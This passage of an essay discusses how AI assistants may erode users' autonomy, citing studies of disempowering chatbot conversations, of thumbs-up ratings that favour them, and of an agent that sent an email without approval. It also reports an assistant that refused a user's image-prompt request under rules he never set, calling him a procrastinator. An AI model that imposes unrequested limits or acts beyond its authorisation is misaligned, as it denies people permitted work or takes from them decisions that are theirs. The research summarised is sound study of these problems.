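Severe cases are rare, and severe action distortion is the rarest. But Noreen's reliance would probably count as moderate, and nearly 1 conversation in 100 reaches that level of action distortion. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the researchers' illustrative figure, almost 900,000 of them would do so.

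The rate varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some type (the chart in Anthropic's summary puts it nearer 9.5%). The share was about 5% each for society and culture and for health, below 1% each for entertainment and careers, and near zero for software. So of the choices Noreen faces, people seem most inclined to let the chatbot take over the search for a partner.

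In some conversations, users asked an AI what to write to a romantic interest and received a script with the exact words and emojis, along with instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending. They appeared to send the text more or less unchanged and came back for the next message, through 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Some also asked for breakup messages or answers for job interviews. Users fairly rarely pushed back. They had started this themselves by asking what they should say or do, so the AI does not seem to have been pushing proposals on reluctant people.

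In roughly 50 cases that the researchers describe as a group, users sent partners, exes and relatives messages that Claude had written or coached. Many then expressed regret, writing things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". There was evidence that users had acted against their values in 0.018% of all conversations, or about 270, and that they had taken on false beliefs in 0.048%. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments in this sample, but such a case counted only if the user had noticed the influence and mentioned it in the same conversation.

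In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average, for all three types. The ratings fell below average when there were signs that the user had gone on to act or judge against her own values. They stayed high when she had adopted a false belief, presumably because she still believed it. Ratings therefore reflect the harm only after the user has noticed it, and a company that trained on them could reward the conversations that lead to it. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program that learns from human judgments and scores a chatbot's answers during training. On 360 prompts written to elicit disempowering answers, picking the answers the model scored highest did not much change how common such answers were. That is mildly reassuring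 about Anthropic's training, but it also means that this step wouldn't remove the problem.

Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say why. Users may have grown more willing to discuss personal matters. Or, as models improved, users may have had fewer ordinary failures to complain about, which left personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

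The study also covers only one company's chatbot and looks at single conversations, so it misses anything that builds up over months, which is most of what the approver argument is about. The researchers report that the model's ratings came within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a "mild" rating counts as agreeing with a "moderate" one, and the moderate rates are the important ones here. In the test of the preference model, the grader sometimes treated identical advice differently because one answer added a phrase like "but you know best", which may help somebody think again or may only be polite.

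### Executives, trust and terms

People whose job is to approve proposals don't seem to lose their own preferences. Noreen's manager signs the frame orders that Noreen prepares, rarely changes them, and still runs the shop. But the manager also hears from customers, suppliers and other staff, any of whom may tell her that the frames are ugly, and she knows what an order is for before she sees it. The comparison works well for the laptop, since Noreen knows what she needs a laptop to do, but badly for teaching, where she would be approving the aim itself.

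If an AI assistant's past suggestions have been good, a person can reasonably approve the next one without checking it closely, provided she would notice a bad choice, such as a laptop with a poor battery. Her satisfaction with the films it suggests is a less independent check, because approving them may have contributed to that satisfaction. For a better check, on one evening in ten she could write down what she feels like watching before she looks at the suggestions. If her list usually resembles the assistant's, her trust has some basis. If she can't think of anything to write, she may be relying on the assistant to tell her what she wants.

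The best reply is that a person can set the terms in advance, so that each later approval carries out a decision she made with care. One early reader of the earring story said he would wear the earring a day or two a week, and take it off for a month if it ever gave advice he couldn't see a plausible reason for. Yang found a programmer who had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for some, it declined, and he was delighted. Other users described assistants that enforced terms the users had never set. One refused to write another image prompt because the user had already announced several "final" attempts that day, and told him he was procrastinating.

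People seem to know fairly well when they want an AI agent to ask before acting. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students give five tasks to an AI agent, such as finding a payment deadline, comparing internship offers and emailing a professor. The agent sent the email without showing it to them first, and all 20 objected in their written comments, including one who had told it to send the email once it was written. On a scale from 1 to 5, their wish that the agent had asked before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. Checking which file to submit for a grade, the task with the highest stakes, scored lowest, apparently because students could still look at the file before submitting it.

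The researchers call this "delegation regret", and define it as being sorry that an agent acted without authorisation even though it did the job well. Their evidence that the agent did the job well is weaker than their evidence of regret, since the students also rated the email the least successful of the five results (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the others). The sample is small, and the email was sent from a test account. Still, the students sensibly wanted to leave the agent alone on most tasks but see anything that would reach another person before it went out.

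Terms like these protect Noreen from messages she would be ashamed of. But if frequent requests dull attention, a rule to always ask will lead her to pay less attention to each one. The students' pattern avoids this by requesting approval only for the rare action she can't take back. Such terms govern only what an assistant does, though, so Noreen could set them all wisely and still let it give her an ambition.

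### Designs that keep a person judging

To resolve his dilemma about agency and autonomy, Koralus wants AI to ask more and recommend less. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* he proposes systems modelled on Socratic dialogue, which would help people inquire for themselves instead of steering them to a conclusion someone else has picked. He also wants this inquiry to be decentralised, so that no single body decides where people's questions lead. Such an assistant might ask Noreen which part of the school day she would look forward to, and what she would miss about the shop, before it mentioned any courses.

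Questions can steer people too. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates often asks people a long series of questions, and they mostly answer "yes" or "certainly" until they agree with something they would never have thought of themselves. In a sense, they are only approving his proposals. If an AI asks Noreen "Wouldn't you find teaching more meaningful?", she only has to agree, but if it asks "What would you miss about the shop?", she has to supply the answer. A designer who wanted her to keep judging for herself would have to prefer the open question, even when the leading one got a quicker and happier response.

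Stefan Buijsman, Sarah Carter and Juan Pablo Bermúdez take a more practical approach in *Autonomy by Design* (2025). They are concerned with autonomy within a particular field, such as medicine, finance or education, and they divide it into skilled competence and the capacity to form authentic values about the work. AI support can erode both because it gives no reliable sign when it is wrong, and because people's values can shift without their noticing. They recommend three kinds of design:

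- *Specifying roles.* The designers settle in advance which parts of a decision belong to the person.
- *Defeaters.* The system gives her signals that count against its own proposal, so that she knows when to doubt it.
- *Reflective practice.* It helps her look back over past decisions and ask whether they match what she cares about.

Defeaters address the most plausible step in the approver argument, that steady success stops people checking. An assistant that proposed teaching could add that it had given little weight to her remarks about hating noise. Yang similarly recommends that when a draft departs from what the user asked for, the assistant should say so outside the draft and get her approval for the change. That would probably have caught most of the suspension letters, since the people who sent them had no warning that there was anything to look for.

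People don't much like designs that make them think before taking an AI's advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested several such designs with 199 participants, including having people decide first or wait for the answer. People relied less on wrong advice, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than those who don't. In Yang's experiment, asking whether the user wanted to hear the assistant's view cut the share of people who sent their letter from 88% to 61%. Some of those who held back may have been glad to reconsider, but for others, who had made up their minds, the question was one more obstacle.

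So a designer has to choose which decisions are worth interrupting someone for. For Noreen, washing powder and most films aren't worth it, but her application is. The assistant could ask her to write a few sentences about why she wants to teach before it shows her the finished form. It could easily write them for her, but then she would only be approving its proposal again.
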